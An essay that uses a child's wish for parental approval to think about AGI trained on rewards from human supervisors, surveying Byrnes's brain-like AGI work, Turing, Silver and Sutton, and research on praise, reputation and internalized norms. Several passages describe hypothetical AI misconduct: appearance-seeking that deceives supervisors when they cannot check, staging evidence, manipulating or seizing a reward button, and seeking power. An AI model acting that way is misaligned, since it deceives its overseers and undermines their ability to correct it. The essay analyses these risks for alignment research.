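# What the human drive for approval shows about an AGI rewarded by its supervisors

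## In what sense is human approval a reward delivered by a supervisor?

Social approval is the favourable judgement that people pass on one another's conduct. Parents, teachers, friends and employers express it through praise, affection, attention and status, and express disapproval through blame, coldness or exclusion. Children experience both from infancy, and most grow up to follow the norms of the people around them. Some do so because they have come to care about the norms themselves, some mainly because they want to be well thought of, and most for a mixture of both reasons.

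Engineers train some AI systems in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. When a person judges the system's conduct and gives the score, the reward is supervisor-delivered, and that person's role is roughly that of a parent. AI safety researchers want to know what such training would produce in an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects as people do. The AGI might adopt its supervisors' norms, want their approval, or care only about appearing to deserve it. Human upbringing offers a long record of how approval affects a capable learner, but the comparison is only partial because the child's own brain determines whether a parent's praise acts as a reward, and how strongly.

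### Reward, value and credit

In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, the journalist Kahn (2026) describes reinforcement learning as trial and error to maximise a reward set by the trainer. He likens it to operant conditioning, the psychologist's term for strengthening behaviour by rewarding it.

A girl is learning the piano, and each evening her father asks how long she practised. When he has been at home and heard her, he knows the answer, and he praises her honesty if she tells the truth, even if she practised for a disappointing ten minutes. When he has been out, he cannot tell whether her answer is true, and he does not mention honesty.

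A primary reward is one the learner has from the start. Nobody has to teach a child that eating when hungry feels good or that injury hurts. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from primary rewards. As part of his argument, he says that if programmers set the reward of the game-playing program MuZero to zero in every situation, it will produce random outputs forever. This is a good reason to think a learner needs some innate reward, but weaker evidence that innate rewards lie behind every human desire. Praise may be a primary reward, or children may learn to value it because it tends to come with food, comfort and treats. The example of the girl works either way, as long as her father's praise produces some reward in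 her brain.

Her value function is her learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is, and it guides what she chooses. Suppose praise is worth 10 units and she starts out expecting nothing. A common learning rule moves the estimate part of the way towards what happened:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − old estimate)

With a learning rate of 0.2, her estimate after successive evenings of praise runs 2, 3.6, 4.9, and reaches about 8.9 by the tenth. The difference inside the brackets is the prediction error. Once she fully expects the praise, the error is zero and further praise no longer changes her estimate. The fuller rule, temporal-difference learning, adds the reward received to the estimated value of the next situation, so earlier signs of praise, such as her father's smile, also gain value. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, some dopamine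 neurons respond in a way that closely parallels these prediction errors, which is one reason to take the scheme seriously as a partial description of the brain.

The rule does not specify which features of the evening should get the higher estimate. Working that out is called credit assignment. The girl might attribute the praise to telling the truth, to her father believing her, or to something irrelevant, such as the chair she sat in.

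A reward can train a learner that never wanted it. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes pictures a reinforcement learner as an agent that acts on its current desires, accompanied by a little demon that alters those desires as rewards come in. On this picture, praise might leave the girl wanting to be truthful, with no thought for the praise, or it might equally leave her wanting praise. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes compares wanting the reward itself to addiction. People get hooked on a drug by taking it, not by hearing that it exists, because experience has to change the value function first. After that, they can pursue what they want with skill and foresight. Someone who has eaten one delicious restaurant meal can book another table and work out which bus to take round the roadworks.

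### Three motives behind the same answer

After a year, the girl answers truthfully every time her father has been listening. At least three motives would lead her to do this. If she is norm-holding, she wants to tell the truth whether or not anyone approves or finds out. If she is approval-seeking, she wants her father to think well of her, and so far he has done so because she was honest. Some approval-seekers want to deserve that good opinion, and the middle column of the table describes them. Others are appearance-seeking, which means they are content to look honest. In each row of the table, the true answer is ten minutes, but her father would be more pleased to hear half an hour.

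| Situation | Norm-holding | Approval-seeking | Appearance-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched: he heard her practise | Tells the truth | Tells the truth | Tells the truth |
| Unwatched: he was out and cannot check | Tells the truth | Wavers: a lie would please him, but the praise would feel hollow | Says half an hour |
| Praiser mistaken: he heard a neighbour's piano and thinks she did half an hour | Corrects him | Torn; corrects him if she expects credit for owning up | Agrees with him |
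| Able to influence the praiser | Gives him better information | Charms him and steers the talk towards what he admires | Stages the evidence, for instance by playing a recording |

Almost all of her father's praise falls in the top row, where the columns do not differ. Suppose her value function adds up points for three features of an evening: her answer was true, her father believed it, and he was pleased with her. On every evening when he listened, all three were present and the reward was 10. Any split that adds up to ten predicts that reward exactly, including ten points for truth alone or ten for being believed alone. Because the prediction error is zero for all of these splits, another year of the same praise would not distinguish between them.

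If on some evenings he mistakes the neighbour's piano for hers and praises a false answer, the only weights that fit both kinds of evening give truth no points. So if praise alone shapes a learner that fits its rewards closely, and its teacher is sometimes wrong, the learner will drift towards valuing appearances. *The alignment problem*, a chapter of Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI, lists "reward ambiguity" and bad credit assignment among the obstacles to giving an AGI the intended motives.

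Good conduct in private is also harder to interpret than the table suggests. The girl may picture her father's face while she is alone at the piano. Byrnes proposes an innate "Approval Reward" that would make this picture rewarding in itself. If so, she can be seeking approval even when nobody is there. Her honesty when unwatched is evidence against appearance-seeking, but it does not prove that she holds the norm.

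### From the child to the machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) suggested that engineers program a "child machine" and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. Engineers would build the machine so that events shortly before a punishment signal became unlikely to recur, and events that led up to a reward signal became more likely to recur. He added that these definitions did not presuppose any feelings in the machine. He had built one such machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

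Turing thought reward and punishment could "at best" be part of teaching. If the teacher has no other means of communication, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels too, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. An evening's praise likewise conveys little more than a yes to the girl, so it cannot single out a motive. Turing also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil. He described learning as "a search for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher", and thought there were probably a great many satisfactory solutions. All three of the girl's motives are satisfactory solutions in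 this sense.

When human supervisors reward an AGI, they take the father's place and their scores take the place of his praise. Like the girl, the AGI has a value function. Its reward function, the part of the program where designers write down what counts as reward, corresponds to her primary rewards. In the revised chapter *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes defines that problem as how to give an AGI the motivations its designers intended. In the example, that means getting the left-hand column when the evidence comes from the top row.

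Byrnes describes the bluntest version of such training in *Reward button alignment*. He is writing about brain-like AGI, which he defines in *Self-dialogue* as AGI that works by techniques similar to the human brain's. Programmers connect the reward function to a button on a wall. They show the AGI the button on video, press it a few times themselves, and build a record of pressing it when they said they would. Because the press is conspicuous and reliably comes just before the reward, credit assignment leads the AGI to want the press, and it would do real work to get one. Byrnes imagines giving it $100,000 and promising to press the button if the supervisor can later withdraw $1 billion and a further year of checks finds no law-breaking or other "funny business". He thinks the arrangement would work until the AGI could manipulate the supervisor or seize the button, and he calls the plan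 terrible. This case belongs in the bottom row of the table, though the learner is far more capable than a child.

Byrnes describes a variant in which the button is hidden from the AGI. Supervisors sometimes pause the AGI after it sends an email, score the email, and deliver the reward as they restart it, so the AGI never sees a disapproving face. Sending a good email would then get the credit for the reward and feel satisfying in itself, as swallowing food does to a hungry person. Byrnes still expects this AGI to try to gain power, because its reward would remain behaviourist, his term for a reward that depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world.

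In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to rewards from human "prejudgement", where an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent with such rewards cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. People can supply grounded signals too. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. A neural network would combine signals to suit the user's goal, such as heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter. The user's reported satisfaction would then be used to adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe user feedback as the top-level goal, with the environmental signals optimised beneath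 it.

People should give mistaken praise less often when they judge results instead of plans, since they seldom err about whether they liked a cake. But the reward still depends on what a person reports, and the system could change that report by means other than baking better. Silver and Sutton reply that the system can correct its reward function when people show concern, much as people revise the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming those goals. They grant that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. It also relies on people noticing the problem, and an appearance-seeking agent would have reason to stop them from noticing.

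David Silver has since left Google DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Kahn reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. Richard Sutton left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that keep learning while they run (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

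Researchers disagree about whether AGI will resemble a brain. Many think large language models may reach AGI without continual learning, and the essay in Asterisk accepts that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety. The narrower comparison with praise would still hold, because developers already train language models partly on human ratings.

### Where the two cases differ

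The girl's mother, classmates and piano teacher all form opinions of her, and they know different things and talk to each other. If she tells her father a false story, he may find out when he next talks to the piano teacher. An AGI may have many supervisors too, but if they all score it by one set of instructions, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

The child is also weaker than the adults who judge her, and when she grows up she will be roughly their equal. She can charm her father, but she cannot take control of his judgement, let alone that of everyone she knows. Evidence about people therefore comes almost entirely from learners who had to live with their approvers' opinions, whereas Byrnes's worry about the button concerns a learner that might not have to live with them.

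The girl's early lies are clumsy and do little harm, and adults have years to catch them before she has much power to misuse. The button scheme reverses this order, because Byrnes specifies that the AGI should already understand the world well when someone first presses the button. It would therefore know from the start of its training what supervisors can and cannot see.

She also has other drives, such as hunger, curiosity, play, and an affection for her father that doesn't depend on his approval. A commenter on *Reward button alignment* noted that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, and suggested that an AGI might likewise want to stop craving the button. Byrnes replied that people have such second thoughts because they have many innate drives that compete with the drug, and that in his scheme the programmers would have turned those other drives off. If he is right, an AGI would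 lack part of what keeps most people from living for approval alone, unless its designers supplied it.

The largest difference is where the reward arises. The girl's father gives her a sound and a smile, but her own brain produces the signal that trains her. On Byrnes's theory, as Asterisk presents it, the hypothalamus and brainstem form a mostly inborn "steering subsystem" that generates training signals for the parts of the brain that learn. Songbirds are a clear example. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memory. The older bird provides a model but no rewards. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals.

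The theory is, in the essay's words, "far from validated in its details", but it fits a 2023 study of mice. The study found a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect to find the detailed instructions that evolved. The parts of the brain that learn may be close to what Turing hoped a child's brain was like, a notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", but the parts that reward seem to have more built in.

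Because the girl's brain computes the reward, the same words of praise can mean a great deal from a teacher she admires and nothing from a stranger. The reward can also depend on what she knows about herself. If her father praises her for playing that was really the neighbour's, she may feel ashamed. A score that supervisors send to an AGI would be the same whether or not the AGI knew it had earned the score, unless the designers wrote a reward function that took the AGI's own thoughts into account.

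## Is the wish for approval innate, and how might the brain produce it?

Researchers disagree about why the girl's brain turns her father's praise into a reward. Approval may be a primary reward, one that evolution built into people. Or babies may learn to value smiles only because the people who smile at them also feed them, warm them and pick them up.

Culture may also help produce the wish for approval. Many researchers think natural selection gave people special mental equipment for learning and obeying norms. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023), disputes this. Heyes traces the case for it to Sripada and Stich (2006), who argued that every society has norms, that norms matter a great deal to survival, that children follow and enforce them early, and that people obey them even when they have nothing to gain. She thinks that general-purpose learning, which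 people share with many other animals, explains much of this, and that the rest comes from a "cognitive gadget", a way of thinking about rules that children assemble through their dealings with other people. Her argument is about norms more than approval. A general-purpose learner still needs rewards to learn from, so someone could agree with Heyes about norms and also believe that a smile is innately pleasant.

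### What would separate the two accounts

People everywhere want approval, but this is weak evidence that the wish is innate. All human babies depend on adults for food and comfort, so all of them have the chance to learn that approval helps them get both.

A more informative test would be to stop rewarding the girl after she is praised. Suppose she values praise only because a treat worth 10 units has always followed it, and ten evenings of treats have raised her estimate of praise to 8.9. If the treats stop, the learning rule from the previous section lowers her estimate by a fifth each evening. It falls to 7.1, then 5.7, and after ten evenings it is below 1. If praise is a primary reward, her estimate will instead settle at whatever praise is worth on its own. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that the brain promptly unlearns a learned desire once it stops predicting reward. People continue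 to enjoy compliments that bring them nothing else, so on his view something innate must be rewarding them.

This is a reasonable argument, but in ordinary life approval keeps leading to other rewards. Popular children get invitations, well-liked employees get promotions, and a stranger's compliment that brings no reward still resembles earlier compliments that did. A clean test would need a child whose carers gave approval that was never followed by other rewards, and nobody could ethically arrange that.

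Heyes proposes a "poverty-wealth scheme" for testing her account against its rival. Researchers would ask whether children develop an ability despite little relevant experience, which would point to genes, or only when their experience is rich enough to teach it. Praise is hard to study this way because nearly all children get plenty of it, though some get less than others. *Your smile won't affect me* reports an association between how adults' brains respond to reward and how much antipathy their mothers showed them in childhood. This link would be expected if smiles get their value from the care that comes with them. But it could also arise because cold mothers pass on their genes, or because a harsh childhood dulls an innate response.

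### Praise and money in the scanner

Izuma, Saito and Sadato compared approval with money in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008), scanning 19 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In one task the participants could win money, and in another they learned what impression they had supposedly made on other people. Winning money and gaining a good reputation activated overlapping parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that is important for learning from rewards. The team took this as support for a "common neural currency". Their press release, the National Institute for Physiological Sciences' *Praise = money?* (2008), likened being nice for the sake of one's reputation to working for a salary.

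Later evidence supports this overlap fairly well. *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward* again found that social and monetary incentives activated a shared network that included the ventral (lower) part of the striatum. However, *Your smile won't affect me* found that the ventral striatum became active when people expected a smile but not when they expected money.

However, comparing praise with money is a poor way to tell whether the wish for approval is innate, because people learn to want money. If praise and money produce similar brain activity, that shows at most that praise works like something adults have learned to value. Byrnes's theory also places the striatum in the part of the brain that learns, not the part that generates primary rewards. The striatum could therefore look the same in a scanner whether the wish for approval was innate or learned.

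Inferring reward from striatal activity is also risky. In many of these experiments participants win by guessing correctly, so the striatum might be responding to being right. *The Cerebellum and Striatum in Reward Processing* tried to separate caring about being right from caring about reward. When participants could gain something good, the ventral striatum was more active after correct guesses than after incorrect ones, for both money and social feedback, which fits either explanation. Praise and money could also activate different cells that the scanner can't tell apart, because each point in a typical image is a few millimetres across and contains a huge number of neurons.

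### When children begin to care who is watching

Children adjust their behaviour to an audience before they can explain why. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, tested 96 children of about five. In the stealing task, each child needed one more sticker to complete a sheet and could take it from a sheet meant for a child who would come later. Children stole in 24% of trials when they were alone and in 4% when an unfamiliar child was watching. In the helping task, they could give a spare sticker to the next child, and did so in 11% of trials when alone and 28% when watched. The difference in stealing was statistically reliable, but the difference in helping was only a trend. Because the watcher was a child rather than an adult, fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation.

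Some effects appear even earlier. In *Early Reputation Management*, three-year-olds were more generous after exposure to eyes, although in interviews children do not express concern for their reputation until about eight. Young children also lie to look good. In *Being honest won't pay*, five-year-olds kept most of their stickers and then told another child that they had shared more than they had. This is appearance-seeking, like the girl's claim to have practised for half an hour. Children do not begin to predict that other people will tell such lies until about seven. *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds* reports that telling children aged three to five that they had a reputation for being smart made them lie more in a guessing game.

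These results suggest that the wish for approval does not depend on sophisticated reasoning about reputation, but they do not show that the wish is innate, since a five-year-old has had thousands of chances to learn what adults praise. Some studies also find no effect. In *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, typically developing children playing an online sharing game gave no more when someone was watching them.

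Engelmann and colleagues also tested 14 chimpanzees, who could pull a rope to move food towards or away from a low-ranking female. The chimpanzees helped in 34% of trials when a high-ranking male was watching and 36% when he was absent, and they stole in 20% and 23%, respectively. This might mean that humans have evolved something chimpanzees lack, but chimpanzees also grow up without words of praise or talk about reputation. The tasks also differed, because a child who stole got the missing sticker, while a chimpanzee who "stole" only put the food where neither animal could reach it. A dominant male also may not think better of a chimpanzee for feeding a subordinate. The experiment is better evidence that chimpanzees do not seek a reputation for cooperation than that they have no wish to please.

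The social psychologist Mark Leary has argued that self-esteem works as a "sociometer", a gauge of how far other people accept us. In a 1995 experiment with adults, he and his colleagues told some participants that they would work alone. Those who thought the group had rejected them felt worse about themselves than those who thought it had chosen them, but those who thought they had been assigned to work alone at random showed no such drop. So the drop came from the group's judgement rather than from working alone. Leary thinks the gauge evolved, but people who learned early in life that rejection does them harm might react the same way.

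### Byrnes's proposed circuit

One difficulty for the innate account is that other people's opinions are abstract. Genes can build a detector for faces, but the girl has learned everything she knows about her father, and her genes could not specify in advance how her brain would store it. Byrnes offers a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint now in its third version. In the girl's case, it works as follows.

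1. Her father turns to face her. Innate detectors in her brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of moving, and they switch on a signal that means she is thinking of another person. Through learning, the thought of him alone can also switch it on.
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws her attention away from her own bodily feelings. Her brain has already learned, from her own case, which patterns of activity go with feeling pleased. While her own feelings are out of the way, any such pattern comes from her idea of her father. If he looks happy, there is a faint echo of happiness in her brain, and because the signal is on, the circuit registers the happiness as his.
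3. Another part of the circuit tracks whether she regards him as a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure counts as good and an enemy's pleasure counts as bad.
4. Her arousal, meaning the jolt of alertness she feels on noticing him, reflects how much seems to be at stake. It makes the response stronger or weaker.
5. The result is a reward or a punishment, which trains her value function.

Byrnes does not give an equation, but his description comes to roughly this:

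reward = arousal × friend-or-enemy setting × how pleased the other person seems

Suppose the setting runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and three people look equally pleased, at 2 units. A teacher the girl admires, who produces arousal of 3, gives her a reward of 6. A friendly stranger, who produces arousal of 0.5, gives her a reward of 1. A rival she hates, who also produces arousal of 3, gives her a reward of −6.

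Byrnes used to think we want approval from people in proportion to how much we admire them. He now thinks the strength of this desire depends on how high the stakes feel, since people react strongly to the approval of a boss they like only mildly. He says his nine-year-old son craves his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

So far the circuit responds to how another person feels, whatever the feeling is about, which would seem to produce sympathy and not a wish for approval. Byrnes's answer depends on timing. The circuit fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact or deliberately gets our attention, and at such moments that person is usually thinking about us. The girl's brain therefore tends to credit the reward to her father being pleased with her, instead of to his being pleased in general. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards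 into four groups:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| She sees a friend | Sympathy Reward: she wants friends to be happy | Approval Reward: she wants friends to think well of her |
| She sees an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick fights with them |

Approval Reward is the pleasure we get when people who matter to us seem to feel good about us or what we are doing, and the displeasure we get when they seem to feel bad about us. If the girl hears her father laughing at a book in the next room, she gets Sympathy Reward. If he looks up from the book and smiles at her playing, she gets Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward could lead her to do him a kindness in secret, while Approval Reward gives her a reason to want him to know about it.

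Either reward can come from a thought alone. Someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment feels good then, even if they are alone. According to Byrnes, learned associations feed into the reward circuit itself, so a thought can set off a real reward. This affects how long such feelings last, because a learner that had only associated the thought with reward would unlearn the association once reward stopped following the thought.

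The cell groups in this circuit are hypothetical, and Byrnes presents his suggested locations for them in the hypothalamus as guesses. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he says he is sure of the innate detectors and the learned associations, but calls his account of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He also accepts that evolution could have used several circuits where he proposes one. The theory is useful mainly because it shows how a fairly simple innate mechanism could make people want something as abstract as a good reputation. This makes the innate account more plausible, but finding the cells, or at least confirming an unexpected prediction, would be much stronger evidence.

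### Autism as a test

If the wish for approval has its own mechanism, some people should have an unusually weak wish for approval but otherwise normal motives. *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism* (Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2011) seemed to identify such people. The researchers asked autistic adults and a comparison group to make charitable donations, sometimes alone and sometimes in front of an observer. The observer influenced the comparison group's donations but not the autistic adults'. Yet both groups did better on a test of sustained attention when watched, so the autistic participants had not simply failed to notice the observer. The researchers concluded that autistic people cannot take into account what others think of them.

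If so, the problem lies in working out other people's opinions, and the reward for a good opinion might be intact. *Reputation management* (2013), a study of 19 autistic and 20 typical adults, attributes the difference to a weaker tendency to manage one's reputation rather than a lack of ability. *Audience effects* notes that about 30% of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder, which tends to make people react more strongly to an audience. A group average could therefore hide large differences between individuals.

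Byrnes has another explanation. He thinks many autistic people have an easily triggered arousal system, which makes eye contact overwhelming, so they avoid it. Their circuit would then fire mostly when other people are not thinking about them, leaving them with a weak drive to be admired but fairly typical compassion. In *Reduced social preferences in autism*, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2012) found that 16 autistic adults who could donate to 50 charities gave less overall than the comparison group, and the gap was especially large for charities that help people. Donations are an imperfect measure of compassion, but this result doesn't fit Byrnes's explanation well.

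Brain imaging of autistic people does not point to a specific problem with approval either. Baumeister, Moessnang and colleagues (2023), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in autism spectrum disorders*, scanned 212 autistic people and 181 others. Participants pressed a button quickly to win either a coin or the sight of a smiling face. The autistic group showed less activity in the ventral striatum while expecting either reward, which suggests a general difference in reward-seeking. A smaller trial, *Assessment of Reward-Related Brain Function After a Single Dose of Oxytocin*, found no difference between the groups in its placebo condition. A stranger's smile for a fast button press is also a weak test of how people respond to approval from someone who matters to them.

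An audience does not always change how much typical adults donate. In *Green when seen?*, people gave an environmental organisation an average of €0.51 when observed and €0.52 when not. So one experiment in which autistic adults give the same amount whether or not they are observed is not strong evidence that they lack a drive for approval.

### Psychopathy and low arousal

People with psychopathy, whom Byrnes calls sociopaths, are callous, manipulative and largely free of guilt. Byrnes suggests that this stems from chronically low arousal. Because arousal multiplies the output of the circuit he proposes, low arousal would weaken both sympathy and the wish for approval, while leaving drives such as hunger at normal strength. He thinks this also explains why sociopaths seek pity so readily, because people who get little Approval Reward don't mind looking pathetic as most people do.

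Psychopathy has other possible explanations. The psychologist James Blair attributes it to a weak response to other people's fear and sadness, so that hurting them never comes to feel bad. Joseph Newman attributes it to attention, arguing that psychopaths pursuing a goal fail to take in anything outside it, including how others react. David Lykken found in the 1950s that psychopaths were poor at learning to avoid electric shocks. If people learn to value approval partly because disapproval comes with punishment, then someone who learns badly from punishment would care less about approval, even if the drive for approval isn't innate.

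Grandiosity is another problem for the theory, since it is on the standard checklist for psychopathy and does not suggest indifference to admiration. Byrnes could reply that people with psychopathy want others to fear them, because he proposes a separate drive for that. But he also predicts that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, which he says he has not checked. Low arousal could weaken both drives but weaken compassion more, but a theory that allows so many outcomes is hard to test.

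Byrnes himself raises the possibility that arousal makes all good things seem better and all bad things seem worse, not just social ones. In that case, low arousal should also blunt a psychopath's enjoyment of food and money, so it would not explain why psychopaths care so little about other people's opinions in particular.

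## How can a norm followed for approval become a person's own?

Whether the girl at the piano was born wanting her father's approval or learned to want it, the wish gives her a reason to be truthful only while truthfulness pleases him. The philosopher Kelly describes a similar case in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*. A driver who loves speed stays under 55 miles an hour to avoid a ticket, but speeds up where she knows there are no police. Kelly calls this an incentivized norm. People follow an internalized norm more directly, and rewards and punishments affect them less. People can also know a rule without feeling any pull to obey it, as a scholar may know the customs of ancient Sparta.

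Kelly quotes several definitions of an internalized norm that don't quite agree. The economist Herbert Gintis says people enforce such a norm on themselves, partly through shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem. Gavrilets and Richerson say that acting on the norm has become an end in itself. Suppose the girl tells the truth when her father is out, but only because lying would make her feel ashamed. She meets Gintis's definition but not Gavrilets and Richerson's, and theories of internalization differ most over cases like hers.

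### Wanting to deserve praise

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith wrote that people naturally want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", meaning fit to be loved. In the same way, they want to be praiseworthy as well as praised. Smith pointed out that sensible people get little pleasure from praise for something they did not do, and can be content to deserve praise they never receive. This would explain why the girl may feel ashamed when her father praises her for the neighbour's playing.

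A child learns to judge herself by first judging other people and then noticing that they judge her. Adam Smith compared society to a mirror, because he thought someone who grew up alone could no more assess his own character than see his own face. But real onlookers often lack the facts or have something to gain, so she learns to view her conduct as if she were an onlooker who knew the facts and had no stake in the matter. Smith called this imagined onlooker the impartial spectator. Her father may believe that she practised for half an hour, but the spectator knows that it was ten minutes, so lying to her father cannot win the spectator's approval.

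Smith argued that the wish for praise alone would only have made people want to appear fit for society, so nature also gave them a wish to be fit for it. He clearly saw the difference between the two wishes, but his explanation of the second is weak because he simply assumes it.

Smith thought people depend more on praise when they are less able to judge their own work. A mathematician can check a proof, but a poet is never sure that a poem is good, and so relies on what others think of it. Smith had heard that the public neglected Newton's *Principia* for several years, and doubted that this troubled Newton for a quarter of an hour. The playwright Racine, by contrast, stopped writing for the stage after *Phèdre* had a poor reception. On this view, people want praise partly because it is evidence about their work.

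### Who gives the approval, and why it works

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman first distinguished people who conform in public from people who are privately persuaded. Reports of "brainwashing" in Chinese prisons convinced him that this was too simple. The prisoners came to believe what their captors told them, but the beliefs stayed separate from their other values and needed constant outside support. *Processes of Opinion Change* (Kelman, 1961) therefore described three processes, which he thought usually occur in combination.

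In compliance, a person goes along with someone to get a reward or approval from them. The girl tells the truth when her father can check, and would say something else if he preferred it. In identification, she adopts a way of behaving because it belongs to a relationship that helps define who she is. She sees being truthful as part of being her father's daughter and sincerely believes in it, so she is truthful even when he is out. But the belief affects what she does only when that relationship is on her mind, so she might fib at a summer camp where nothing reminds her of home. In internalization, a term Kelman used more narrowly than most writers do, she accepts the norm because it fits values she already has. For example, she wants to play well, and she sees that a false practice record would mislead her teacher about what she needs to work on.

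Kelman expected the source of a person's influence to determine which process followed, and he tested this in an experiment published in 1958. As Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, recounts, Black first-year college students heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. One speaker came across as able to give or withhold things the students needed. Another was attractive, in the sense that students would want a relationship with him, and another was credible, meaning expert and trustworthy. A fourth, for comparison, had little of any of these qualities. Each student then gave opinions on three questionnaires:

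| Condition | Speaker sees the answers | Speaker is on the student's mind | Speakers whose influence showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | Yes | Yes | Powerful, attractive, credible |
| Unwatched | No | Yes | Attractive, credible |
| Unwatched and not reminded | No | No | Credible |

In a later experiment, Kelman promoted a new science education programme in two ways. Some participants heard that groups they liked supported it and groups they disliked opposed it. Others heard how it would encourage personal responsibility, a value they already held. The second group's new opinions depended less on being reminded of the speaker, were more flexible, and were easier to apply to other issues.

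If these results carry over to children, a child whose parent controls the treats will be truthful when the parent can check, a child who adores her parent will be truthful when she thinks of him, and a child who trusts her parent's judgement may be truthful more widely. The results also show that researchers can tell identification from internalization only if they stop both watching people and reminding them of the person who influenced them. However, Kelman measured opinions after a short recording, and an opinion on a questionnaire is much easier to keep than an inconvenient habit of honesty. Internalization in his sense also requires the new norm to fit values the person already has, so it cannot explain how a small child gets her first values.

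### The inner critic

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the psychologists who founded self-determination theory, are interested in how far people experience an action as their own choice. They arrange reasons for doing something on a scale, and use "internalization" for any movement down it. Applied to the girl, the scale runs as follows:

| Type of regulation | Why she says "ten minutes" |
|---|---|
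| External | Her father will be pleased, or cross if he catches her lying |
| Introjected | She would feel like a bad person if she lied, and feels proud when she does not |
| Identified | She thinks it matters that people can believe what she says |
| Integrated | Honesty also fits with her other commitments, such as being a good friend and a serious musician |

On Deci and Ryan's scale, identification means agreeing with the value of the rule, whereas Kelman used the term for attachment to a person. Intrinsic motivation, which is doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, lies beyond the end of the scale. Even a person with fully integrated reasons for being honest may therefore sometimes find it unpleasant.

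Introjection is an intermediate case because the girl now enforces the rule herself but has not come to agree with it. She scolds and praises herself as her father would, so she stays honest when he is away, and in the table from the first section she would look just like a norm-holder. But she is still working for approval, now her own, and would probably be glad of an excuse. If she sat at the piano for half an hour but played for only ten minutes, saying "I was at the piano for half an hour" might be enough to quiet her conscience. It would not satisfy someone who cared whether her father believed the truth.

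In 1989 Ryan and James Connell asked schoolchildren why they did things such as homework. Children who gave introjected reasons reported trying hard, but they were also more anxious and coped worse with failure. Those who gave identified reasons enjoyed school more and coped better. Reasons next to each other on the scale also correlated more strongly than reasons far apart, which suggests that the ordering is real. These are correlations in what children said about themselves, so they do not show that changing a child's reasons would change the child's anxiety. Anxious children may be more likely to describe their motives as guilt.

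### The imagined approver

Byrnes's idea that a mere thought can trigger Approval Reward could explain the pleasure and pain behind introjection. The reward is much weaker than the one from impressing someone who is present, but it takes no effort and comes immediately. He thinks most people become addicted to it and think about how they would look to someone they admire, perhaps 10,000 times a day and mostly without noticing. The number is a guess, and his evidence is largely introspective. For example, when someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he strongly wants to reread it. He eventually concluded that he was picturing that person enjoying each paragraph.

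Byrnes thinks this is what we sometimes call pride. The girl, alone in the house, writes "ten minutes" in her practice diary and briefly imagines her piano teacher admiring her honesty. She gets the reward without her teacher ever seeing the diary.

Byrnes uses the same idea to explain self-image. Thinking of yourself as a person with an injured knee, unlike just feeling the pain, involves seeing yourself from outside, so the thought tends to seem good or bad according to how other people would react. He also argues that the desires we regard as truly our own are mostly the ones that seem good when we think about ourselves in this way. Someone whose friends admire solitary walks and laugh at reading will regard the wish to walk as a real goal and the wish to stay in bed with a book as a weakness. If the friends were bookish instead, the same person would regard reading as the real goal and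 attribute the wish to walk to restlessness.

The girl wants to say ten minutes and also wants to say half an hour. If the people she admires value honesty, she will see the wish to lie as a temptation and use willpower against it. She might even take a pill that removed it. Approval would then have influenced what she wants to want, as well as what she does. Some evolutionary psychologists attribute such flattering self-images to an instinct for self-deception, and Byrnes used to attribute them to wishful thinking. He now rejects both explanations because, on his account, she does not have to fool herself about anything.

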